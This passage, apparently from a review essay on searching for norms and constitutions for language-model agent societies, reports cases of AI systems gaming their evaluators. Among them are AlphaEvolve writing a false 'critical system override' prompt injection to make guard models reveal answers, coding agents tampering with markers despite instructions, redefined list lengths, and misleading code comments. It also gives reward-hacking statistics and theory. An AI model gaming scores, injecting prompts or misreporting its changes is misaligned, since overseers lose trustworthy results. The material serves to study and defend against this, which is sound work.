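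The researchers built a stricter benchmark with varied inputs and starting conditions. On it, their search still found kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, which is far less than the original claim but still useful. The archive of about 30,000 kernels that Sakana had published in February still had to be used with care. When researchers used it as a comparison in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), they took the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each problem and used a review procedure to check it for gaming. If the kernel was rejected, they moved to the next fastest. They had to work down the list this way because fake speed-ups are concentrated among the fastest entries.

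### AlphaEvolve and its verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. For most of them, it evolved programs that search for a mathematical object, such as an arrangement of points, and a verifier scored the best object each program found. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and did worse on the other 8. The cheating the mathematicians reported occurred in a project that also produced new mathematics.

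One weakness the researchers name is a verifier that checks only some of the infinitely many points where a condition must hold. In an invented example, a problem asks for a function that is positive everywhere, but the verifier checks only whole numbers. The function 0.1 − sin²(πx) passes because it equals 0.1 at every whole number, though it drops to −0.9 halfway between them. For some geometric problems, the researchers wrote deliberately strict verifiers. In one search for arrangements of points, a candidate scored minus infinity if any two points were too close together or any three were nearly in a line, since rounding errors could have made such arrangements look valid.

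Other exploits involved language models inside the evaluator. In a guessing game, the evolved program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It could pay to ask simple questions of an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and had instructions not to reveal it. At first the programs asked sensible questions, such as whether the function was periodic. Later ones worded their questions so that the oracle revealed the formula while answering. After that, the search mainly made programs faster at extracting the formula this way. The researchers stopped the leak by restricting the oracle's answers to "yes" and "no", but the cheap model still often answered incorrectly.

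The most instructive case for evolved norms is a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind Door A. The prizes are $0, $100 and $110, and the player may ask two yes/no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve evolved a program that asked its questions in English, and cheap language models played the guards. The program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

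Within minutes the search had found a strategy that wins $110 every time if the guards play correctly. It uses questions of the form "If I asked you whether the prize is behind Door A, would you say yes?" A liar would lie about the prize, and then has to lie about that answer too, so the two lies cancel out. But the models playing the guards got confused by such questions, and the strategy earned only $83 on average. The search went on to try different wordings:

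| Wording of the question | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| The original truth-forcing question | $83 |
| The same question, phrased more carefully | $93–94 |
| A direct question presented as an objective fact-check | $96 |
| A request to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| A false report of a system error that requires truthful answers | $103 |
| A false "critical system override" that suspends the guard's role | $110 |

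The mathematicians could follow this progression because AlphaEvolve's language model wrote explanations of its proposals. It identified the guards as the bottleneck and then suggested prompt injection, which means using text to override a model's instructions. One proposal included the words "we attack the framework of the simulation itself".

The simulator scored a correct solution too low, which created the reward for cheating. The attempts also moved gradually from honest to dishonest. Careful phrasing scored slightly higher than the original question, pretending scored higher still, and nothing in the score would stop the search at the point where a person would object. Something similar could happen to a constitution. If the agents misunderstand a good rule, the search may replace it with wording that happens to make that particular model act correctly.

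AlphaEvolve also produced a brittle result without any exploit, on a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The prompt asked for a construction that works on an n-by-n grid for every n, but this request had no effect on which programs survived, because the evaluator tested only perfect-square values of n, such as 4, 9 and 16. The search found programs that were optimal for those values, but one of them performed inconsistently on other grid sizes.

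### Evidence from 2026

AlphaEvolve's users have continued to run into exploits. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports one user's account of a program that defined its own version of a list, Python's basic container for data, and changed what "length" meant. An evaluator that checked the list's length would have received whatever number the program set. By that time AlphaEvolve had a critique agent, a language model that reviews a new experiment for known loopholes before the search begins. It caught common ones, but hacks still emerged often during searches.

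Safety researchers have met the same problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The search produced reward hacks, and the team had to put a lot of work into the evaluation environment. On the test data, the final designs improved on the starting probe by less than their progress during the search had suggested.

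The best-documented case of 2026 is in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, which, unlike the collections of anecdotes, reports how often the hacking occurred. It covers thousands of runs in which agents repeatedly rewrote code to raise a score, using three leading models and five agent designs. The agents could see their results on one set of tests, and the researchers withheld another. They counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the hidden one did not. By that measure, 73.8% of the optimizations on KernelBench were hacks, as were 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a benchmark of algorithm-design problems. The share rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

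These figures are high partly because the definition is broad. A program that fits the visible tests too closely, or that had a lucky measurement, counts as a hack even if it exploits no bug. The runs also differ from a population-based search with an archive. Still, a user who adopted the winning program would be equally disappointed in each case. The figures also rise with the number of steps, as one would expect if further optimization finds more flaws in the tests.

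### How language models differ from blind mutation

The clearest difference is speed. Node 114 was two modifications away from the starting agent, while the hide-and-seek players needed hundreds of millions of games to learn to surf on boxes. A language model can also infer what an evaluator rewards without seeing its code. AlphaEvolve's model wasn't told that the guards were unreliable, but inferred it from a sound strategy that kept scoring below $110.

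Training on human text makes some exploits easier to find. A model that has read about prompt injection, for example, can immediately write a fake system override. The same training can also steer a search away from exploits. AlphaEvolve's model tried clearer questions before false ones, and most of the Darwin Gödel Machine's modifications were ordinary improvements to a coding tool. When language models rewrite constitutions, their edits also tend to gradually move towards productive rules.

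A model's good habits offer limited protection, because a search needs to find an exploit only once. If a model proposes an exploit in 1% of its rewrites, independently each time, the chance of at least one in 150 rewrites is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 78%. If the exploit scores higher than the legitimate candidates, selection will keep it and the search will give it to the model as an example to build on. Instructions can lower the rate, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents tampered with the markers despite explicit instructions to leave them alone.

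Language models make some exploits easier to catch because they often write down what they are doing. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Some prompt-optimization systems also write their hacks into the prompt. But more than a quarter of Thaman's episodes had no stated rationale, and a misleading explanation can be worse than none. For example, someone who skimmed the comments on node 114's code would have thought it changed the log format.

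How far these cases apply to evolved constitutions depends on what a candidate can access. The kernels and coding agents were programs, and their exploits worked through memory, logs and redefined data types. A constitution can't delete a log or change the scoring code unless the agents that follow it have the means to do so. The guard puzzle is a closer match, because its evolved English sentences affected the score only through the behaviour of other language models. The search still found a way to exploit those models. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the model that rewrote the constitutions was also given each parent's results, which are enough to infer much of what the evaluator rewards.

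## Theory: why selecting on a score finds its flaws

Simply picking the highest of many scores can leave a search with an overrated candidate, even if nothing in the search is trying to cheat. How large the overestimate gets and what would remove it depend on whether it comes from luck, the simulator or the scoring formula.

### Luck

Suppose a search tests three equally good rule sets, and each score contains a random error that averages zero. The highest score is still too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can be substantial even when every estimate is unbiased.

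With 30 equal options, the figure is about 2.04 standard deviations. Assume that the score of each rule set varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the search averages K runs per rule set. The winner's score is then too high by an average of

2.04 × 0.05 / √K

This comes to 0.072 for two runs, 0.046 for five and 0.032 for ten. Increasing the number of runs fivefold, from two to ten, removes only a little more than half of the error. The error grows slowly as candidates are added, with a multiplier of about 2.5 for 100 equal candidates and 3.2 for 1,000.

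Real candidates differ in quality, so the best one often wins on merit and the effect is smaller. In 2007 Smith and Winkler published a corrected table for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing is one standard deviation of the error, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard deviations, and the best option wins 73% of the time. If the spacing is three standard deviations, the excess falls to 0.07. Their original paper gave 0.22 for a spacing of one because of an error in their simulation.

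Rerunning the winner removes this bias. The new runs had no influence on the choice, so luck is as likely to lower their average as to raise it. In the example, the average of ten new runs would typically be off by about 0.016 in either direction. The bias partly returns if someone reruns several finalists and again reports the highest result.

Smith and Winkler instead propose combining each score with a prior estimate of how good such candidates usually are. Suppose the rule sets' true values have a standard deviation of 0.03, and two runs leave an error of 0.035. Then only about 42% of a candidate's lead over the average is likely to be real, so a lead of 0.07 probably means a true lead of 0.03. Some readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the idea, objected that it isn't clear where the prior should come from. In a search over rules, the other candidates'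 scores can provide a rough prior.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in searches where language models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. Every round used the same test items, and the search kept the best of four rewrites if it beat the current instruction. With 16 test items, the final instruction's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on 600 items the search had never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh items removed the average bias in the reported gain, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not produce better final instructions, so the results are more useful for reporting a search's gains accurately than for improving the search.

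Some gains are too large for luck to explain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) examined a run of GEPA, a program that evolves prompts. If nine prompts had been equally good, picking the one that scored best on 100 tasks would typically have shown a gain of 2.6 points by luck, and the gain would have exceeded 4.6 points only one time in twenty. The actual gain was 6.0 points, and 4.4 points on a separate test set.

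A drop in score between the search and a later test can come from luck during the search or from a difference between the two sets of tasks. In *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), language models tried to improve the software around an AI agent, and in 115 of 162 runs the final test score was lower than the best score seen during the search. *HarnessOpt-Bench* notes that either cause could explain this. Fresh runs in the original setting would help to tell them apart, since a drop there would point to luck.

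### The simulator

A rule set's simulated score is the sum of its value in real use, the error the simulator adds for that rule set, and luck. Averaging over more runs reduces only the luck, so the score approaches the true value plus the simulator's error.

More runs can even make the outcome worse. Suppose one rule set exploits no bug, scores 0.55 in the simulator and is worth 0.55 in use, while another scores 0.60 because of a bug and is worth only 0.40. If the standard deviation is again 0.05 and each gets two runs, the search picks the second about 84% of the time. With ten runs each, it picks the second about 99% of the time, because averaging over more runs reduces the noise that could put the first ahead.

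A wider search is also more likely to select the exploit. If we compare the same two kinds of rule set without luck in the scores, and one candidate in 1,000 is the exploit while the rest are honest, the exploit wins whenever the search finds it at least once. For N independent candidates, the probability of this is 1 − 0.999ᴺ.

| Candidates searched | Chance that the exploit wins | Winner's average score | Winner's average real worth |
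|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 90 | 8.6% | 0.554 | 0.537 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.582 | 0.455 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.600 | 0.400 |

The wider search returns a higher score but a worse candidate. Someone who checked a few random candidates would almost certainly find them all sound. These figures assume that candidates are independent, which is unrealistic because evolutionary search breeds new candidates from high scorers. If a partial exploit scores a little better, as in AlphaEvolve's guard puzzle, the full exploit can appear much sooner than the figures suggest.

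Holding back some data for a final test doesn't help if those data come from the same flawed source as the rest. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model predicts past outcomes accurately and the analyst splits the sample properly, yet the option the model rates highest is worth nothing. The past data contain few examples like that option, so a large error there hardly affects the model's overall accuracy. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller exploited much the same weakness in its simulator.

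### The score

A perfectly accurate simulator can still measure the wrong thing. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest are unlikely to lead in skill by as much as they lead in height. The optimizer's curse is the case where luck separates the proxy from the goal. The difference can also be permanent. If productivity includes buildings that nobody needs, a rule set that produces many of them will score too high in every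 run.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system into a range where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds, as when the search in Punch's project put all the carbon atoms in one place. In a simulated society where agents meet and trade, a low number of attacks may be a sign that they get along. A rule that kept them from ever meeting would bring the number to zero, but it would then no longer measure how well they get along.

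In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection to the goal, like a teacher who changes students' grades without teaching them anything. A constitution could do this by telling weak agents to hand over whatever a strong agent demands. Recorded thefts would fall because the weak agents would be giving their goods away, but those agents would lose as much as before.

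Adversarial Goodhart requires other agents with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Similarly, a norm that rewards agents for reporting thieves could lead selfish agents to make false accusations. A search would probably miss this problem if all the agents in its simulations were cooperative.

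The harm depends on how large the rare discrepancies are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the discrepancy distribution, and that long tails favour Goodhart's law. Bugs can produce something like a long tail because they leave most scores unchanged and inflate a few enormously.

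Stopping early can therefore be better than searching longer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that under broad conditions, as selection on a proxy gets stronger, the true reward changes direction at most once. If it rises at first, it either keeps rising or reaches one peak and then falls. Finding the peak requires an independent measure of the true reward, which the designer of a social simulation usually lacks.

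### When a proxy is safe to optimize

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether a proxy could be safe no matter how the search proceeds. They compared policies, which specify how an agent acts in each situation, and called a proxy hackable if some policy A scores higher than some policy B on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true reward.

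Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. In this example, leaving rooms out is safe only if together they are worth no more than any single room that is included.

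The main theorem covers decision problems with a finite number of states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means that at least one policy can have all its action probabilities shifted slightly, in any combination, and still be in the set. If the true reward does not give every policy in such a set the same value, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same value.

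The proof relies on a policy's expected reward being a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless two reward functions rank policies the same way, some small change in these frequencies raises one total and lowers the other. Any open set of policies contains two that differ by such a change. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't avoid the problem, because those sets contain open sets too.

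A search over constitutions compares a finite number of texts, so this theorem doesn't apply to it directly. For finite sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues proved that every true reward has an unhackable proxy that distinguishes between some policies without matching the true ranking exactly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a missing condition, that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. Two candidates never meet this condition, because any two points lie on one line. If they differ in true value, any proxy that distinguishes between them either ranks them correctly or reverses them.

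With more candidates, a proxy can be unhackable because it scores some of them equally, but it may still not be useful. Suppose an honest rule set is worth 0.55, a deceitful one 0.30 and an idle one 0.20. A proxy that scores them 0.55, 0.60 and 0.20 is hackable because it ranks the deceitful set above the honest one. Lowering the deceitful set's score to 0.55 makes the proxy unhackable, since it no longer reverses the order of any pair, but a search using it would still have to choose between the honest and deceitful sets at random.

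Restricting a search to a few candidates therefore offers limited protection. The finite result guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but not that the Stability Score is one, and checking this would require knowing how the candidates truly rank. Each new rewrite also adds a candidate for which the proxy might fail. A restriction helps most when people can examine every candidate, but in that case they may hardly need the score.

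The definition of hackability is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a reversed pair even if the difference is tiny or no search would ever find the policies, so a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a less strict definition, used by Cassidy Laidlaw and others. Under this definition, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with lower true reward than the reference. For an evolved constitution, the natural reference would be the human-written rules it is meant to replace.

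*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the analysis to flawed simulators. As with proxy rewards, if a set of policies contains an open set, a simulator that ranks those policies differently from reality must rank some pair in the opposite order, unless the simulator or reality gives every policy the same value. The reassuring result for finite sets does not carry over to simulators, because the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe simulator.

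The paper limits how serious the reversals can be. The limit depends on δ, the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for what happens next, and H, the number of steps over which rewards effectively count. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, two policies that swap order between the rankings can't be more than about H²δ apart in both. For 40 steps and an error of 0.001, the limit is 1.6 points out of a possible 40. An error of 0.01 raises it to 16 points, too high to be much use. The actual reversals may be far smaller, but nobody knows δ for a simulated society of language models.

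### Are written rules safer to search over than behaviour?

A search over rules will probably find fewer exploits than Sims's search did. His search could set the timing of every movement, whereas a constitution is a few sentences that people can read and reject. Language-model agents also interpret a rule using everything else they have learned, and often read an odd instruction sensibly, which mostly limits the search to ordinary behaviour. The searches have also been small. In the invented example above, 90 candidates had less than a 9% chance of including the exploit.

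On the other side, a good society involves honesty, fairness and consent, which are harder to measure than the distance a robot walks. The Stability Score leaves them out. As in the cleaning robot example, that omission is risky for anyone who thinks honesty matters more than the absence of theft.

The simulated agents are also models, and their errors may be concentrated in unusual situations that nobody has checked. Unlike gravity, which doesn't respond to a robot's design, people and AI agents respond to the rules they live under. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points to the Lucas critique in economics, which warns that a policy based on a model of past behaviour can fail when people adapt to the policy. A norm that works on agents new to it could similarly fail once they learn to get around it.

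The two cases mostly involve different failures. Short rules and sensible agents should make bizarre exploits like those of Sims's creatures less common, but they can't add a term for honesty to a score that lacks one. Small searches are less likely to find a rare exploit, but if they are small because each game takes a lot of compute, they will probably also run few games per candidate, so luck will affect the scores more. Evolved rules will probably fail less absurdly than evolved bodies, but in ways that are harder to notice.

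### Control and creativity in open-ended search

All these arguments assume that the search is designed to maximize a fixed score. Open-ended search often has a much looser connection to what its designers want. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that this creates a tension between creativity and control. They compare two societies trying to develop a particular technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it is likely to make unexpected discoveries, including dangerous ones. The other controls what each scientist does, which is safer but may prevent the discoveries it needs.

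They distinguish between the designer's ideal objective, the explicit incentives in the program, and the incentives the resulting agents acquire. In biological evolution, the explicit incentive is to survive and reproduce. Humans evolved hunger and sexual desire, which used to serve this end, but people now overeat and use birth control. In the constitution search, the ideal objective is a society that works well, and the explicit incentive is the Stability Score. Kumar and colleagues gave the search no explicit guidance towards cooperation, so any cooperation had to come from that score and from what the language models already knew.

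Ecoffet and colleagues argue that divergence isn't always a failure, since much of what people value, including justice and creativity, depends on humans having moved beyond reproduction as a goal. They also give examples of people succeeding and failing to steer such processes. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but the cane toads brought to Australia to control pests caused great damage and left the pests unaffected. The paper offers research questions and few firm recommendations. One practical proposal is to run the search in a crude simulator and test the results in a more accurate one, which takes fewer resources than testing in the real world.

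Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, make a stronger claim. They define an open-ended system as one whose products are both novel and learnable. Products are novel if an observer who stops learning at some point will always find some later ones harder to predict, and learnable if an observer who sees more of the history predicts better. This definition implies almost directly that nobody can foresee everything the system will make, so a safety check on its current products may not hold for later ones.

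This argument shows that a system is unpredictable but not that it is dangerous, since a system could produce surprising but harmless poems indefinitely. Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, where improving any two must worsen the third. They illustrate this with OpenClaw, an AI agent whose community had built more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days of its launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. Safety work fell behind rapid growth in this case, but that doesn't prove the trade-off is unavoidable.

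The argument applies less to the constitution search, which was not open-ended, than it would to a society of agents that kept rewriting its own norms while in use. Sheth and colleagues suggest several safeguards, including a set of constitutional rules that the system must never break. When the search rewrites the constitution itself, such rules offer protection only if the search cannot change them.

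They also argue that coordination in a controlled setting is not evidence that groups of agents will develop cooperative norms on their own and regulate themselves reliably, because the same group dynamics can amplify failures elsewhere. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is much more enthusiastic about open-ended systems but agrees that they bring additional risks. It recommends working on safety and open-endedness together, since the right safeguards may depend on how the system is built.

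## Simulations in which norms evolved, and attempts to repeat them

Researchers were evolving norms in simulations decades before language models existed. In "An Evolutionary Approach to Norms" (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked how a norm could survive if punishing people who break it leaves the punisher worse off. His model was simple enough for others to rebuild, and the attempt to do so nearly twenty years later is still one of the best warnings about evidence from such simulations.

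### Axelrod's norms game

The game has 20 agents. In each round, every agent gets one chance to defect, meaning to act selfishly. A defector gains 3 points and each of the other 19 agents loses 1, so the group loses 16 overall. Each chance has a known probability S, drawn at random between 0 and 1, that any given agent will see a defection. An agent that sees one can punish the defector, who then loses 9 points, while the punisher loses 2.

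Agents have two inherited traits. Boldness is the highest risk of being seen at which an agent will defect, and vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it sees. After every four rounds, agents that scored well above average leave two offspring, those well below average leave none, and the rest leave one. Occasional mutations change the traits.

If the other agents have an average vengefulness of V, a defection is worth, on average,

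3 − 9 × 19 × V × S

When everyone always punishes (V = 1), defecting raises an agent's expected score only if S is below about 1.8%. When V is 1/7, the threshold is about 12%, and when nobody punishes, defecting always raises the score. Punishment therefore deters defection, but only the punisher loses points for carrying it out. Agents that leave punishment to others tend to score better, so vengefulness falls and boldness then rises. Axelrod ran this game five times for 100 generations. The runs ended in three quite different ways, but he correctly concluded that the norm would usually collapse.

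Axelrod then added a metanorm, which let agents also punish anyone they saw ignoring a defection. This again lowered the punisher's score by 2 and the target's by 9. The same trait, vengefulness, governed both kinds of punishment. This time the norm became established in all five runs, and Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defection if the starting conditions are favourable enough.

### A thousand runs instead of five

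Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games and ran each 1,000 times for up to a million generations. After 100 generations of the metanorms game, the norm was almost always in place, as Axelrod had found, but in the long run it usually collapsed.

The norm's success causes the problem. When hardly anyone defects, there is almost nothing to punish. Other agents are also unlikely to see the few defections that occur, so an agent that ignores one will probably not be punished for it. Vengefulness therefore stops affecting the scores and drifts at random. If it happens to be low when defections return, the defectors prosper and the norm collapses.

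Axelrod's result was misleading even though it didn't depend on a bug. It was correct for 100 generations, but it did not show whether metanorms can sustain a norm. It also made the starting conditions seem more important than they are. Because mutation can turn any population into any other, the starting conditions don't affect how often the norm holds in the long run. *Axelrod's metanorms models* points out that they would matter without mutation, since a population of identical agents would never change.

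Galan and Izquierdo also varied details that Axelrod had chosen more or less arbitrarily:

| Change to the metanorms game | What happened to the norm |
|---|---|
| Mutation rate cut from 1% to 0.1% | Collapsed much sooner and rarely recovered |
| Cost and penalty of punishing non-punishers cut to a tenth | Collapsed quickly |
| Gain from defecting raised from 3 to 10 | Held in almost all runs |
| Parents chosen by comparing random pairs of agents | Collapsed quickly, and almost always in the long run |

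A stronger temptation to defect protects the norm by favoring slightly bolder agents. Selection depends on how an agent scores relative to the others. In a population that always punishes, an agent with boldness b leads a typical rival by an average of 4b − 84.5b² points per round. The 4 is the defector's gain of 3 plus the rival's loss of 1, and the second term is the net effect of punishment. This lead is greatest when b is 4/169, or about 2%. Raising the temptation to 10 changes the 4 to 11 and raises the best boldness to about 7%. Agents then defect visibly often enough to keep punishment in use, and those that fail to punish get caught.

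Galan and Izquierdo answer the objection that no real society keeps the same rules for a million generations. They argue that a generation in the model has no fixed length in real time, and that a short run can show only that metanorms delay a collapse. The result with weaker punishments is harder to dismiss because it doesn't need a long run. In Axelrod's version, an agent could gain at most 3 points per round by defecting but lose up to 3,078 for failing to punish. Galan and Izquierdo consider weaker punishments more realistic, since people seldom scold colleagues for failing to scold a latecomer.

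*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which language-model agents played this game and did evolve metanorms. But when the prompts made agents very bold and very vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of the ten runs, and they punished those who punished cheating, so the mechanism meant to protect the norm protected cheating instead. The experimenters think the agents saw punishment of cheating as a disturbance of order.

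### Searching for rules before language models

In Axelrod's model, a norm is a pattern in what the agents do. Other researchers searched directly for rules to give agents. Hjelmblom's *Offline Evolution of Normative Systems* (2015) used a genetic algorithm to find rules for three agents exploring a grid. The agents could see only nearby squares and preferred ones that no agent had visited. Each candidate rule set had 24 norms, which could prohibit a move depending on how close it brought one agent to another. Each norm had nine options, so there were about 8 × 10²² possible rule sets.

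The score was the share of squares that the agents visited in a fixed number of moves, averaged over three grids of different shapes. A rule set scored zero if it ever left an agent with no permitted action. A rule set that allowed everything scored about 0.78. After 100 generations of 100 candidates, the best score was just over 0.86, or roughly three more squares per run.

Hjelmblom then read the best rule sets and found that some of their norms could never prohibit anything. One, for example, applied only under two contradictory conditions. Such norms survived selection because they did no harm. He reduced the rest to two rules of thumb, which prohibit agents from stepping onto a neighbour's square and, at a certain distance, from moving closer. In new runs these two rules gained two to three squares, which is most of the original improvement. This is a good way to use evolved rules, since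 the final ones were short enough to understand and he tested them again. But he tested them only in the same simulation and left further validation to future work.

In 2018, Javier Morales and colleagues took a different approach and searched for evolutionarily stable sets of traffic norms, such as when a car should give way at a junction. Rules spread through the simulated population if they helped cars avoid collisions, and they looked for sets that no driver would gain by abandoning while the others kept to them. Such stability is valuable because a rule that works only if nobody looks after their own interests is likely to be brittle. But this stability depends on the alternatives and payoffs in the model, and Morales and colleagues tested it only in simulated traffic.

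The AI Economist, a 2020 project led by Stephan Zheng at Salesforce, used reinforcement learning rather than evolution to search for income tax schedules. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded them and built houses, while a planner set the tax rate for each income bracket. The planner's score was the society's productivity multiplied by a measure of equality.

Some workers learned to game the tax schedules by alternating between high and low incomes. As a made-up example, suppose the tax is 50% on the first 50 coins earned in a period and 10% above that. A worker who earns 50 coins in each of two periods pays 50 in total, while one who earns nothing in the first and 100 in the second pays only 30. The workers were exploiting the tax rule rather than a bug in the simulator, as one would expect of agents with interests of their own.

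The planner continued to learn alongside the workers, so its schedule had to work despite this behaviour. In the simulation, the schedule improved the trade-off between productivity and equality by 16% over the best of the standard schedules. The researchers also tested a learned schedule on people recruited online, who played a simplified version of the game. With these players, it achieved about the same trade-off as a standard schedule based on the work of the economist Emmanuel Saez, but did better on a measure that gave more weight to the poor. The advantage found in simulation therefore carried over only in part. The researchers could discover this because they tested on people, which neither of the other two projects did.

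### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied norms that language models write for themselves. Twelve agents, all run by the same model, start with 10 units each. Each round pairs the agents at random, and one agent in each pair decides how much to give the other, which receives double that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a giver can gain from giving only if generosity improves its reputation. Before deciding, the giver is told what the recipient last gave to someone else, what that agent had given before, and so on, up to three steps back.

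Each agent follows a one-sentence strategy that it wrote before the game. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. This continues for ten generations. Agents would finish with an average of 30,720 units if all of them always gave everything, and with 10 if nobody gave anything.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models, all now well out of date. On average, cooperation rose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents. It fell in all five runs with GPT-4o, but it had started so low that the absolute change was tiny. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, cooperation rose in several runs and then crashed.

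Vallinder and Hughes call Claude's cooperation reliable, but it failed to develop in two of their five runs. Three successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The outcome seems to have depended on the first generation, which gave away an average of 44% and 47% in the failed runs and 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. They suspect that there is a threshold of initial giving below which a society is bound to end up selfish, but five runs are too few to establish one.

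Whether adding a punishment rule helped also depended on the model. In another version, agents could spend resources to destroy twice as many of a recipient's. Claude agents used this option in 0.06% of encounters and ended up somewhat richer on average. Gemini agents used it in 14% and became much poorer. A designer who tested the rule on only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

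Changing the multiplier on gifts from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not alter the overall pattern, but shortening the reputation record from three steps to one weakened cooperation among Claude agents and eliminated it among Gemini agents.

The strategies grew more elaborate over the generations. One Claude agent in the tenth generation opened with a gift of 62%, weighted the three earlier gifts at 76%, 19% and 5%, and planned to give more in the last 14% of rounds. The agents didn't know how many rounds there would be, so the instruction to give more never took effect. Like Hjelmblom's redundant norms, it shows that a rule's presence in a successful strategy is not evidence that the rule helped.

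### Selection or the model's own leanings?

Cooperation might have risen because generous strategies did better, or because Claude tends to make a strategy more generous when rewriting it. Vallinder and Hughes could not separate these explanations, but they noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. If rewriting explains most of the change, the result is evidence more about how Claude rewrites strategies than about the advantages of the norm.

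A control without selection can separate the two. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) used one in a different setting, where twenty agents run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems. The agents differed only in their prompts and were not told how they were paid. When an agent ran out of money, a new agent with a mutated copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the control, which removed agents at random and copied random parents, it rose from 38% to 67%.

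With only ten runs, the rise in the control could have been chance. It could also mean that rewriting alone improved the prompts considerably, though the control replaced agents more often than the market did and so involved more rewriting. The market's final accuracy was significantly higher than the control's, so selection did matter. But someone who saw only the market's results would probably have overestimated the effect of selection.

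Another market charged agents for every token, or piece of a word, that they wrote, and did not penalize mistakes. Accuracy fell to 10%, because agents that wrote less also calculated less carefully. Selection had damaged a trait that the market neither rewarded nor penalized. Selecting norms by a score that omits honesty could damage honesty in the same way, if honest agents tended to be less productive.

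### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repetition of the donor game on current models. The closest evidence comes from other games, and it gives little reason to expect the old ranking to hold. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write cooperative, aggressive and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The strategies competed in populations of twelve until one attitude had taken over. The best result for cooperation when the three attitudes started in equal numbers came from GPT-5.4 Mini, whose cooperative strategies won 70% of the time after the model had revised them, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

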